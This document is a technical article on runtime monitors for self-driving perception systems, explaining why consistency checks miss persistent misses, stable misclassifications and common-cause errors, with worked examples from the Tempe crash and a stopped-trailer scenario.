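# Perception errors that stay consistent over time and escape consistency-based monitors

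## What a perception monitor compares, and four kinds of error it can miss

A self-driving car, delivery robot or warehouse vehicle has a perception system, the sensors and software that turn readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. The software that plans the vehicle's path and controls its brakes relies on that description. Machine-learning models do most of the processing, and they make mistakes, so engineers often add a runtime monitor, which checks the system while it operates and raises an alarm when a stated condition is violated. Depending on the design, an alarm may slow or stop the vehicle, hand control to a simpler backup, or call a human operator.

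Many monitors check for consistency by comparing perception outputs between successive moments or between sensors, and they treat a contradiction as a sign of error. This takes little computation and doesn't require knowing what is actually on the road, but it misses errors that produce no contradiction. For example, perception may never detect an object, or may give it the same wrong label throughout.

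### From sensor readings to tracks

A frame is one sensor reading, such as a camera image, together with the output that perception computes from it. For each frame, an object detector, usually a neural network, produces a list of detections. Each detection has a position (usually a box around the object), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The software discards detections whose score is below a threshold.

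A tracker links the boxes in one frame to those in the next, since these lists contain no such links. The leading approach is tracking-by-detection, which Yang, Shim and colleagues survey in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026). The tracker first predicts where each known object should be in the new frame, typically by assuming constant velocity. It then measures how much each predicted box overlaps each newly detected one, pairs them for the best overall fit, and adds each matched detection to its track. A track is the sequence of detections over time that the system attributes to one object.

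Trackers are designed to accept and drop objects slowly. To keep out phantom objects, a tracker starts a new track only from a confident detection that fits no existing track, and confirms it only after matches in a minimum number of frames. A confirmed track survives a few frames without a match, because partial occlusion, motion blur, or a change in light or apparent size can briefly push a plainly visible object below the confidence threshold. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for running video detection on small devices, bridges at most two such frames in a row. In its pilot tests, windows of five or eight frames lowered accuracy because outdated boxes lingered. A tracker can carry an object across a short gap only if the detector has already found it.

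Safety depends on detection over whole encounters more than in single frames. An encounter lasts from the moment a real object enters sensor range until it leaves. A detector that fails in 5 percent of frames may lose each object briefly now and then, which a tracker can mostly repair, or it may lose one object in twenty for its whole encounter.

Some driving systems use one network to turn raw pixels into steering commands without producing a list of objects, which leaves a monitor little to compare. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a model that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and still outputs explicit objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives safety validation while driving as one reason for outputting objects.

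Nobody can score these outputs against the truth while the vehicle drives, because people or slower software make the reference labels, which record what was really in the scene, afterward. Part of the difficulty is volume. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) observed in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* that companies run their models on orders of magnitude more data than anyone could label. The deeper difficulty is that correct labels during the drive would have to come from an onboard component that already perceives correctly, and the vehicle would use that component to drive. The detector's own confidence can't replace the labels, because a model can deliver a wrong output with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

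### What consistency checks compare

A monitor's consistency check tests whether perception outputs agree with each other, without access to the truth. *PerceMon* (2021), a tool for monitoring perception during operation, works frame by frame on object identifiers, categories, boxes and confidence scores. A temporal check compares the outputs of successive frames, and a cross-sensor check compares the outputs of different sensors or models at the same time.

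Kang and colleagues wrote their flicker assertion, a temporal check, after noticing that detectors trained on still images lose cars for single frames when they run on video. Their program gives each new box an identifier and keeps it for as long as the box persists. The developer chooses a time T. Within any window of T seconds, an identifier may make at most one transition, either appearing or disappearing, so the assertion fires if it appears, disappears and appears again. The check took 60 lines of code. The team inspected by hand 50 randomly chosen flagged cases from video of a street at night. In 96 percent the detector's output was wrong, and in the rest the error was in the step that assigns identifiers.

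An alarm from this check therefore nearly always points to a real mistake. Coverage is the share of errors of a stated kind during which the monitor raises an alarm in time. Fifty flagged cases cannot be used to estimate coverage because they leave out the errors the monitor missed. The check also needs frequent frames, so the team left it out of its self-driving experiment, where the dataset had only two frames a second.

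Other temporal checks detect changes of class and impossible movement. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal language for writing such rules and checking recorded data against them. One rule requires that a new object receive a class within one second and keep that class until it disappears. In an example from KITTI, a public driving dataset, the detector breaks this rule by labeling a cyclist correctly in two frames and as a pedestrian in the next. Another rule forbids objects to "teleport" between frames. The language can also express a rule that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point, which ties a detection to a physical measurement.

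Cross-sensor checks make use of the differences between sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how lidar provides precise geometry, cameras read signs and the colors of traffic lights, and radar measures velocity and works through rain, fog and dust. The check by Kang and colleagues projects each lidar box onto the camera image and counts the lidar boxes that overlap no camera box. The short example they print loops over only the lidar boxes, so an object that only the camera detects never counts as a disagreement.

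Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tested a cross-sensor check on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. They fixed a poster of a car to a box and drove toward it. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model returned a sparse cluster of points with no vehicle class. When the box entered the safety zone, which the monitor computes from speed, steering angle and braking distance, the monitor flagged the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop. The test was a staged demonstration with no error counts. One limit of the check is that a disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong but doesn't show which. When the models' classes, distances and box sizes match within set tolerances, the system treats the data as reliable and passes them on.

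A detector can be fully consistent and still wrong. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) defines a detector's consistency over two similar images as the share of the objects present in both that it either finds twice or misses twice. On street and pedestrian video, widely used detectors scored between 83.2 and 97.1 percent, so flicker is common. A detector that finds nothing would score 100 percent, with an accuracy of zero. Tung and colleagues prefer consistent failures because engineers can investigate a system that always misses the same 5 percent of objects more easily than one that misses different objects in every image. This advantage depends on having reference labels. A runtime monitor has none, so it can catch scattered misses more easily than consistent ones.

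Checks after perception do not close this gap by themselves. Waymo runs a separate onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, but such a layer can reject a trajectory for risking a collision only if something on the vehicle has detected the obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues note more generally that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions and often assume that the output of perception is correct.

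### An error that changed: the Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had perceived her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|
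| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

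The sensors worked, and the system reported no failure during the trip. Relabeling the pedestrian did harm because the software was designed to discard an object's tracking history, including its record of movement, whenever the object's class changed. So it never detected that she was crossing. By the time it placed her in the car's lane, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its limits allowed. It then held off braking for another second, a delay Uber had built in for fear of false alarms.

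A class-change check would have flagged this encounter. The switch from "other" to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact violates the one-second rule of Hekmatnejad and colleagues, who cite the crash as a motivating case. The car was then about 80 m from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s. Braking at the system's own limit of 7 m/s², it could have stopped in roughly 29 m. An alarm might not have led to braking, however, because Uber had added the delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

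If the label had read "vehicle" in every frame from 5.6 seconds on, neither a class-change check nor a flicker check would have fired, because the label would not have changed. The software would have kept her tracking history. It might have used that history to detect her sideways movement, or it might have kept assuming that a vehicle follows its lane. The table gives some support to the second possibility. At 3.9 seconds and again at 2.5, the label had held just long enough for the software to use the history, and both times it predicted travel along the neighboring lane.

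The crash also involved an error that stayed the same while the label changed. According to the NTSB, the system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The label was therefore wrong for the full 5.6 seconds. A consistency check could have caught the case only because the label changed from one wrong class to another.

### Four errors that contradict nothing

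In a persistent miss, the system never detects a real object during the time it has to react. An overturned truck lying across a lane is a plausible example, since a detector trained on images of upright trucks may not detect one on its side. Without detections there is no track, so a temporal check has nothing to test.

In a stable misclassification, the system detects an object throughout but always gives it the same wrong class. For example, the detector might label the KITTI cyclist "pedestrian" in every frame. This satisfies the rule against class changes, but the planner then predicts that the cyclist will move at walking pace.

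A common-cause error is one that redundant sensors or models make together because of something they share. Fog scatters both laser and visible light, so a camera and a lidar can miss the same parked car at the same time, and comparing their outputs reveals no error. The shared cause may also lie in the training data. Ferreira and colleagues, who list the overturned truck among their examples of unfamiliar scenes, say that backup sensors cannot handle such cases. That seems too strong for a lidar whose software detects only solid surfaces, but it is a fair warning about two learned models trained only on upright trucks.

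Last, a physical adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern designed to make a perception model err and placed in the scene, for instance on a sheet stuck to the back of a van. Paint can have a similar effect. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines on a road surface that lead a model to report a lane, and they expect attacks of this type to get past general-purpose monitors. A patch that works from every distance and angle during the approach fools the detector for as long as it is in view.

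These categories overlap. "Persistent miss" and "stable misclassification" describe the output, while "common-cause error" and "physical adversarial patch" describe the cause of the error. For example, one sheet on one van could produce a persistent miss in two camera models at once. The distinction still matters because each kind needs a different test.

### A stopped trailer

From here on, the example is a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that comes within 100 m of a trailer stopped in its lane. The car's perception system produces 10 frames a second. The car needs 0.5 s to act on a detection and then brakes at 6 m/s². These are ordinary values; for instance, the lidar on Uber's test car had a range of just over 100 m.

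During the delay the car covers 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 m. Braking from 25 m/s takes another 25² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 52 m. The total is about 65 m, which leaves 35 m before the car must begin to react. At 25 m/s those 35 m last about 1.4 s, so perception has 14 frames to report the trailer. If the tracker requires matches in three consecutive frames to confirm a track, the first detection must come no later than frame 12.

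With T set to one second, the flicker assertion fires if the detector finds the trailer in frames 1 to 5, loses it in frames 6 and 7 and finds it again in frame 8, because the identifier has made three transitions in under a second. If the detector misses the trailer in all 14 frames, there are no transitions, so the assertion does not fire.

A late detection also passes. Suppose the detector first reports the trailer two seconds after it came within 100 m and never loses it. The track has made one transition, which the rule allows. By then the car is 50 m away and needs 65 m to stop, so even under full braking it hits the trailer at about 13 m/s. This was a persistent miss by the definition above, because the detector missed the trailer for the whole time the car could still have stopped.

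## Working out which errors a given check cannot detect

The flicker assertion cannot fire while the detector misses the trailer in all 14 frames, and an engineer can work this out on paper before any test drive. The same method works for other consistency checks. The engineer lists everything the monitor reads and writes the monitor's condition as a formula. For each kind of error, the engineer then writes down the outputs that perception would produce and evaluates the formula on them. If the condition still holds, the monitor raises no alarm.

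The list of a check's inputs has to include only what the check reads. *PerceMon*, for example, reads time stamps and the attributes of detected objects. It does not read the image or any detections that fell below the confidence threshold, so no PerceMon rule can depend on them.

### Two scenes with the same outputs

A monitor's verdict depends only on what it reads, including anything it has stored from earlier frames, so the same inputs always give the same verdict. Suppose a perception error in one scene produces the same outputs that an error-free system would produce in another scene that could really occur. The monitor must then either raise an alarm in both scenes, which is a false alarm in the second, or raise none and miss the error in the first. This holds for any monitor, from a short script to a neural network, because the argument assumes nothing about how the monitor works.

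The perception system gives the same outputs for the missed trailer as for an empty lane. A monitor that caught the miss from these outputs would also raise an alarm at every empty lane, and the car could not drive.

Detecting an error therefore causes more false alarms when the matching scene, in which the same outputs would be correct, is more common. Suppose perception labels a cyclist "pedestrian" throughout. If the cyclist rides at walking pace, a real pedestrian could easily produce the same outputs. If the cyclist rides at 8 m/s, hardly any pedestrian could, and a check that flags pedestrians moving that fast would expose the error, though it would occasionally flag a sprinter too. Looking for the matching scene can thus suggest a useful check as well as rule one out.

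Engineers who diagnose faults in machines use the same test. Schmidt's lecture notes at Çankaya University give the standard definition for systems that run through a sequence of separate events, only some of which an observer can record. A permanent fault is diagnosable if, within some fixed number of events after it occurs, every run that fits the observations contains the fault. It is therefore undiagnosable if even one fault-free run keeps fitting them. An empty road fits 14 frames in which no trailer is detected, and it would fit 14,000, so waiting longer does not help a monitor find the error. For a perception error, the fixed number must also be small, because the car has only 1.4 seconds to react.

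In practice, the outputs in two scenes seldom match exactly, and a statistical detector might use the small differences to tell the scenes apart. But Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) proved in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* that under some conditions no anomaly detector can distinguish a run with falsified sensor data from a normal one.

### One rule and four traces

An engineer evaluating a condition by hand needs it stated unambiguously. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues proposed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for this purpose in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*. A temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time, such as "always" and "in the next frame". TQTL also has variables for the objects in a frame and for frame numbers, so a formula can compare an object now with the same object later. PerceMon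 evaluates formulas in TQTL and in an extension that handles the overlap of boxes.

Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give this example:

G( x. ∀id@x ( C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7 → G( y. x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 → C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6 ) ) )

The formula means that whenever the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must keep classifying the same object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames. G means "always", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The variables x and y store frame numbers, and ∀id@x means "for every object id that the detector reports in frame x". C is the object's class, and P is the detection confidence.

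Fainekos and colleagues point out that the rule needs no reference labels. They applied it to the output of the neural-network detector SqueezeDet on the KITTI driving data and found a violation where the cyclist vanished in frames 84 and 85.

The evaluation depends on two conventions, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues state for their own extension of TQTL. A statement about an object that is absent from the frame counts as false. "For every object, the condition holds" means "there is no object for which the condition fails", so it is true in a frame without objects.

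In each of the following traces, a real cyclist is in view for six frames. The numbers are confidence scores, a dash means the detector reports nothing, and no condition applies after the last frame.

| Trace | Reported class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | cyclist | 0.85 | 0.84 | – | – | 0.82 | 0.86 | broken |
| Persistent miss | none | – | – | – | – | – | – | holds |
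| Stable misclassification | pedestrian | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | holds |
| Correct detection | cyclist | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | holds |

In the flicker trace, the detector reports a cyclist with confidence 0.85 in frame 0. Because this is above 0.7, the rule requires the detector to keep reporting the same object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 up to frame 5. The object is absent in frame 2, so the statement about it is false and the trace violates the rule.

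During the persistent miss, no frame contains an object. No object can therefore break the condition, and the rule holds in every frame.

The misclassified cyclist does appear in every frame, but as a pedestrian. The "if" part of the rule requires a cyclist, so it is false. An implication with a false "if" part is true, so the rule holds again. With correct detection, the "if" part is true in all six frames and the confidence never falls to 0.6, so the rule holds for the intended reason.

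The formula also affects when the alarm comes. PerceMon stores as many frames as a formula looks ahead and evaluates the formula once they have arrived. At ten frames a second, its result for frame 0 would come half a second later, over a third of the time the car has to respond to the trailer. An engineer can avoid the delay by rewriting the rule to look back from the current frame, so that an object classified as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7 at any time in the last five frames must be classified as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 now.

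Loosening a rule can let more errors through, so the evaluation has to be repeated. Fainekos and colleagues offer a relaxed version that also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. This makes sense if the detector often confuses the two classes for a frame or so, but it also passes a detector that relabels a cyclist as a pedestrian and keeps the new label.

### Rules that hold because nothing was detected

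A rule about every detected object is vacuously true when the detector reports none, so a persistent miss does not violate it. The rules from the previous section all hold in this case, because with no detections, no object changes class or teleports and no box lacks a lidar point. For their example rules, Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the object detector always detects objects.

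A rule can also hold vacuously even when the detector reports plenty of objects. One rule from Hekmatnejad and colleagues says that if a pedestrian's confidence is above 0.8, it must stay above 0.7 for one second and no other box may overlap the pedestrian's. They ran it on six KITTI frames, each with at least one reported pedestrian. The highest pedestrian confidence is exactly 0.80, so the "if" part is never true and the data satisfy the rule without testing it.

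*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes an automatic test for this situation. Its standard example is a rule that every request must receive an acknowledgment within ten time units, which any recording without requests satisfies. The algorithm reports each "if ... then" rule whose "if" part stayed false for the whole time in which it could have mattered. The test is meant to keep testers from gaining confidence from recordings that never exercise the rule.

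The report is useful on a test track, where the testers know that a cyclist rode past. If the cyclist rule held vacuously there, the detector missed the cyclist, mislabeled the cyclist, or never gave a score above 0.7. On a public road, the report would appear for every stretch without cyclists, and the monitor cannot distinguish those stretches from ones where the detector missed a cyclist.

The report also misses some stable misclassifications. Suppose the detector labels a pedestrian "cyclist" with the same scores as in the correct trace above. The rule's "if" and "then" parts are both true, so the rule does not hold vacuously. The outputs are the same as those for a correctly detected cyclist.

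Evaluating a formula by hand can also reveal that it differs from its description in words. PerceMon's rule for smooth movement is described as requiring every object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30 percent. The printed formula instead requires the previous frame to contain some object that satisfies the condition "if it is the same object, then the boxes overlap." Suppose a pedestrian's box jumps across the image while a parked car stays in view. The car is not the same object as the pedestrian, so it satisfies the condition, and the rule holds despite the jump. Replacing "if ... then" with "and" fixes this, but the new rule is violated whenever a new object appears, because that object has no box in the previous frame. The error in the printed formula does not show up in traces with a single object, so the hand-made traces should include a second one.

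Adversarial patches need no separate treatment at this stage, because the monitor checks only outputs, not their causes. A patch that hides a van in every frame produces the same outputs as a persistent miss. A patch that works only from some distances may make the detection flicker, which the rule catches.

### Two sensors that agree on a wrong distance

The same substitution works for cross-sensor checks. If both models miss the trailer, the check by Kang and colleagues has no lidar boxes to count, so it passes.

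Checks that compare measured numbers call for some algebra. Let x be the list of true quantities, such as the distance to the trailer, and y the list of readings. A matrix H describes how each reading depends on the true quantities, and e is the list of errors:

y = Hx + e

There are more readings than unknowns, which is what makes a check possible. The monitor estimates x by least squares, which means that it picks the value that fits all the readings best. It then subtracts the readings that this estimate predicts from the actual ones. The difference is the residual r:

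x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy  and  r = y − Hx̂

The monitor raises an alarm when the residual is larger than a set tolerance. Now let the error have the form e = Hc, where c is any list of offsets. Then

y = Hx + Hc = H(x + c), so x̂ = x + c and r = H(x + c) − H(x + c) = 0.

The estimate is wrong by c, but the residual is zero. The middle step uses the matching-scene argument again, since the readings equal those of error-free sensors in a scene where the true quantities are x + c. With ordinary measurement noise added, the residual depends only on the noise, just as it does when the sensors work, so a tighter tolerance causes more false alarms without improving detection of this error.

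Suppose two range sensors both measure the distance to the trailer. There is one unknown, and each reading should equal it, so H is a column of two ones and Hc is an error of c in both readings. If the trailer is 65 m away and both readings are 20 m too high, both sensors report 85 m. The estimate is then 85 m and both residuals are zero.

If the planner brakes as late as its estimates allow, it waits another 20 m and starts to react when the trailer is actually 45 m away, so the vehicle hits the trailer at about 15 m/s.

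A temporal check would not detect this error. The reported distance shrinks by 2.5 m per frame, as it should for a stopped object, because a constant offset cancels when the monitor subtracts one frame's distance from the next. An offset that grows by 0.1 m per frame does not cancel completely, but it only makes the trailer appear to roll forward at 1 m/s, which is also possible.

If only one sensor is wrong, the readings are 85 m and 65 m. The estimate is 75 m, the residuals are ±10 m, and the check fires with any tolerance below 10 m. In general, each residual for two sensors is half the difference between the readings, so errors can go undetected without being identical. If one sensor is wrong by 20 m and the other by 18 m in the same direction, the residuals are ±1 m, and a check with a 2 m tolerance does not fire.

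A third sensor that reads the correct 65 m makes the error detectable, because errors of 20, 20 and 0 m are no longer the same offset in every reading. The residuals are 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3 m, so the check raises an alarm. A majority vote would then discard the only correct sensor. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) represents such mutual tests as a diagnostic graph and derives how many faulty modules the graph can identify with certainty. With three modules, that number is at most one.

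The algebra shows which combinations of errors cancel. Only measurements can establish how often real sensors produce such combinations, which depends on what the sensors share.

### What a stronger rule costs

A designer who finds an error that the existing checks miss can add a rule against it. Late detection is an obvious candidate, since the flicker assertion allows it. PerceMon has a rule that catches some late detections. It requires any object with confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, to have existed in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. The edge condition prevents alarms for objects crossing the border of the camera's view. A distant car whose confidence climbs from 0.72 to 0.78 to 0.82 satisfies the rule, and a car that jumps from 0.6 to 0.85 breaks it. However, a late detection that enters at 0.75 and then rises to 0.85 also satisfies it.

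Suppose the designer closes this gap with a stricter rule: no object may appear for the first time within 65 m, the distance the car needs to stop. If the detector reports the trailer late, the rule fires in the frame of the first report. The planner receives the detection in the same frame, so the alarm gains no time and the car still hits the trailer. The alarm does give engineers a record of a dangerous miss, which they can use to improve the detector. If the detector never reports the trailer, the rule has no first appearance to test and never fires.

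Hekmatnejad and colleagues demonstrate a rule of the same type, which requires that a car driving toward the vehicle existed in the previous frame. In their example from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, a car ahead has no lidar points and no label in one frame, and has both in the next. The data violate the rule in the later frame, after the miss has ended.

Rules that flag sudden appearances also raise alarms when perception is correct. One simulated scene for PerceMon has a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road. If a fully hidden pedestrian steps out from behind a van, a correct detector reports nothing and then a person at close range. A detector that misses a plainly visible pedestrian until the last moment produces the same outputs. To tell these cases apart, the monitor needs information about what the sensors could see.

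Other boxes can supply part of that information. Under Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rule, an object that vanishes away from the image borders must have gone behind another object, which they check by looking for an overlapping box. They applied the rule to the human-made labels of KITTI's 21 tracking recordings and found inconsistent occlusion labels in 17 of them. In one recording of 390 images, they found three wrong labels in under two seconds.

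A designer could reverse this rule for appearances, so that an object may appear at close range only next to a box that could have hidden it. The check would then accept the pedestrian behind the van. It would still raise a false alarm for a pedestrian who comes out from behind a hedge if the detector has no class for hedges, and it would wrongly accept the late detection of a pedestrian who was already visible beside the van.

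Stronger rules tend to mention more objects at once, and PerceMon's computing time grows exponentially with the number of objects a rule compares. Computing time is rarely the limiting factor, though. With ten objects in view, the rule about the previous frame took about half a millisecond per frame, out of the 100 milliseconds available at ten frames a second. The experiment measured only computing time, not how many errors the rules caught.

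### When the monitor's input may be wrong

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) determines which formulas a runtime monitor can decide in several logics with time limits. Its example is the rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant. No monitor can decide this rule, because a grant may always come later, and a new request may always go unanswered. If the grant must come within five time units, a monitor can report a violation as soon as that time passes without one.

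A rule against persistent misses can have the same sound form: every object that comes within 100 m must be detected within 1.4 seconds. A monitor can check this rule in simulation, because the simulator records when each object comes into range, but on the road no input to the monitor records that event. The results of Amara and colleagues apply only where the monitor receives the events that the formula mentions.

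Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, drop the assumption that the monitor receives the system's observations correctly. They define four disturbances, in which an observation is lost, repeated, swapped with its neighbor, or corrupted into a different one. Their logic can express which properties a given disturbance leaves unaffected and when a verdict remains trustworthy despite it. Their motivating cases are communication problems, such as messages from a Mars rover that arrive out of order.

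The framework extends to perception if one treats the detector as the noisy channel between the road and the monitor. A persistent miss then corrupts one observation per frame. Suppose the monitor receives 14 frames showing an empty lane. If at most two observations can be corrupt, the lane was empty in at least 12 frames, so there is no stopped trailer, because one would be there in every frame. If all 14 can be corrupt, the same observations are compatible with a trailer in every frame. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumed limit, which a persistent miss exceeds. An engineer using the logic has to state such a limit, but the evidence for the number has to come from tests of the detector.

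Two other recent proposals change the monitor's input. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate from camera images how well a temporal rule currently holds, and uses a calibration set to give the estimate a guaranteed error bound. On a simulated pedestrian crossing, predicting the scores of the rule's components gave bounds up to four times tighter over long time windows than predicting the current values and assembling the history from them. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that compare the embedding of the current image, a list of numbers computed by a neural network, with the embeddings of reference images. In robot manipulation tests, the monitor's verdicts agreed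 closely with the truth.

A monitor with access to images can in principle distinguish a road with a trailer from an empty road, because the images differ. But it must extract that difference with a learned model, which may overlook the trailer as the detector did. If the model gives both scenes the same embedding, a rule on embeddings gives them the same verdict.

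## Finding objects that are missed in every frame

Consistency checks cannot flag an object that the detector never reports, so engineers have to look for persistent misses in labeled test data. They usually compute recall per frame, which counts each labeled object once for every frame it appears in and gives the share of those appearances that the detector found. A trailer in view for 14 frames counts as 14 appearances. If the detector never finds it, this adds 14 misses, the same as if the detector had lost 14 different objects for one frame each.

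Two detectors can have the same recall but miss objects in very different ways. Suppose a test contains 1,000 objects, each visible for 14 frames. A detector that misses 700 of the 14,000 appearances, but never misses the same object more than two frames in a row, has 95 percent recall. So does a detector that misses 50 objects in all 14 frames and finds the rest in every frame.

Pooled scores hide other concentrated failures in the same way. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, flipped single bits in the numbers that detection networks compute with, as stray radiation can do. For the Faster R-CNN detector on KITTI images, average precision, the standard benchmark score, changed by less than 0.1 percent. Yet the flipped bit changed the output in 0.7 percent of the images, and those images lost a third of their correct detections on average.

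### Scores for a whole encounter

Scoring by encounter groups all appearances of one object. The table shows four possible encounters with the stopped trailer, each lasting 14 frames at 10 frames a second.

| Encounter | Frames with a detection | Share of frames | Time to first detection | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all except 4 and 9 | 86% | 0 s | 0.1 s |
| B | 7 to 14 | 57% | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
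| C | 1 to 3, 13 and 14 | 36% | 0 s | 0.9 s |
| D | none | 0% | none | 1.4 s |

In A, the tracker bridges both gaps. In B, it confirms the trailer in frame 9, after the third match in a row, and the car can still stop. In C, a tracker that bridges at most two frames confirms the trailer in frame 3 and drops it in frame 6, so the car may start to brake and then release the brakes. D is a persistent miss. Per-frame recall over all four encounters is 45 percent (25 of 56 appearances), and it would be the same if the 31 misses fell in any other frames.

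D has no time to first detection, which complicates averaging the encounter scores. If the engineer leaves D out, the other three average 0.2 s, and a detector that used to find the trailer after 1.3 s but now never finds it would get a better average. Counting D with its full 1.4 s fixes this and gives an average of 0.5 s. Even so, one such encounter among a thousand raises the average by only about a millisecond. The number of encounters in which the tracker confirms the object too late for the car to react, or never confirms it, is therefore more useful than an average.

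The nuScenes tracking benchmark has two metrics for how long a tracker misses an object. Track initialization duration is the time from the object's first labeled frame until the tracker first matches it. Longest gap duration is the longest time the object goes without a match. If the tracker never matches an object, the benchmark sets both metrics to the object's whole time in view, and it averages each metric over all objects. Anyone comparing published values should check that the scoring code does this, since code that skips unmatched objects leaves every persistent miss out of the average.

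The benchmark also counts "mostly lost" objects, which the tracker follows for less than 20 percent of their time in view, and "mostly tracked" ones, which it follows for at least 80 percent. Neither category depends on when the misses happen. If a car drives ahead for 20 seconds and the tracker loses it for the last 3, while it brakes, the car still counts as mostly tracked because the tracker followed it 85 percent of the time. A parked car down a side street that never matters to the driving counts as mostly lost if the tracker follows it for only 3 of 20 seconds.

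A good nuScenes result would also be weak evidence that a system can detect the trailer. The benchmark scores vehicles only within 50 m, but the car has to react while the trailer is still 65 m away, so none of the frames in which it could react in time are scored. The dataset has labels for only two frames a second, so at most three labeled frames would fall within the 1.4 s available. Before scoring, the benchmark also drops labeled objects that returned no lidar or radar points, which are among those a perception system is most likely to miss.

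### How long a miss has to last

Counting persistent misses requires a threshold for how many missed frames make a miss persistent. Qutub and colleagues set one to test whether a memory bit stuck at one value makes a detector fail for long enough to matter. They ran a detector, YOLOv3, on 126 consecutive camera frames from a driving dataset published by Lyft, and repeated the run with 1,000 random faults in the network's weights and another 1,000 in its intermediate results. They called part of the image persistently missed if the fault had erased detections there in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames, allowing for some movement between frames.

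The 15 frames come from a reaction time of 0.5 s at 30 frames a second. Qutub and colleagues took this as the time to react to a persistent false target, an object that is not there, and used the same window for real objects that the detector missed. They chose the 10 without deriving it, and they say that the window should follow from the application's safety requirements. Under this rule, persistent misses were much rarer than persistent false objects. Persistent false objects resulted from 1.8 percent of the faults in intermediate results and 3 percent of the faults in weights. A persistent miss could still be severe. In one example, the fault erased up to 96 percent of the area that the detector had marked as occupied.

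Requiring misses in 10 of 15 frames has an advantage over requiring them in all 15, because a few isolated detections do not help the vehicle. Suppose the detector reports the trailer only in frames 3, 7 and 11. The strict definition would not count this as a persistent miss, but the tracker never gets the three matches in a row that it needs, so the trailer never reaches the planner's input. Counting misses in confirmed tracks as well as in raw detections catches this case.

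The length of the window should come from the vehicle's motion. If perception can first detect an object at distance R, the car drives at speed v, needs time t to act and brakes at a, then perception has

(R − vt − v² ÷ 2a) ÷ v

seconds to report a stopped object. With the values from the trailer example (R = 100 m, t = 0.5 s, a = 6 m/s²) and 10 frames a second, the result depends strongly on speed:

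| Speed | Distance to stop | Time left for perception | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 26 m | 4.9 s | 49 |
| 20 m/s | 43 m | 2.8 s | 28 |
| 25 m/s | 65 m | 1.4 s | 14 |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 0.3 s | 3 |

A fixed half-second window (five frames here) would be far too strict at 15 m/s, where a detector could miss a stopped car for four seconds without harm. At 30 m/s it would be too lenient, because missing the car for three frames already uses up all the available time.

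The range R also changes with the weather. If fog reduces it to 60 m, a car at 25 m/s hits a stopped trailer even if the detector reports the trailer in the first possible frame. At 24 m/s the car can just stop, but only if the detector doesn't miss that frame. A test that uses the clear-weather window for foggy recordings would pass encounters that end in a collision.

### Why a low miss rate per frame proves little

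Raising the per-frame miss rate to the power of the number of frames underestimates persistent misses, because it assumes that every frame is an independent attempt. For a detector that misses 5 percent of appearances, this method puts the chance of 14 misses in a row at 0.05¹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. But if the detector cannot recognize an object, such as the overturned truck, it will miss it again in the next frame for the same reason.

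A simple model separates the two cases. Let a share q of objects be ones that the detector always misses, and let it miss each of the others independently with probability p per frame. The probability that an object goes undetected for n frames is then

P(n) = q + (1 − q)pⁿ

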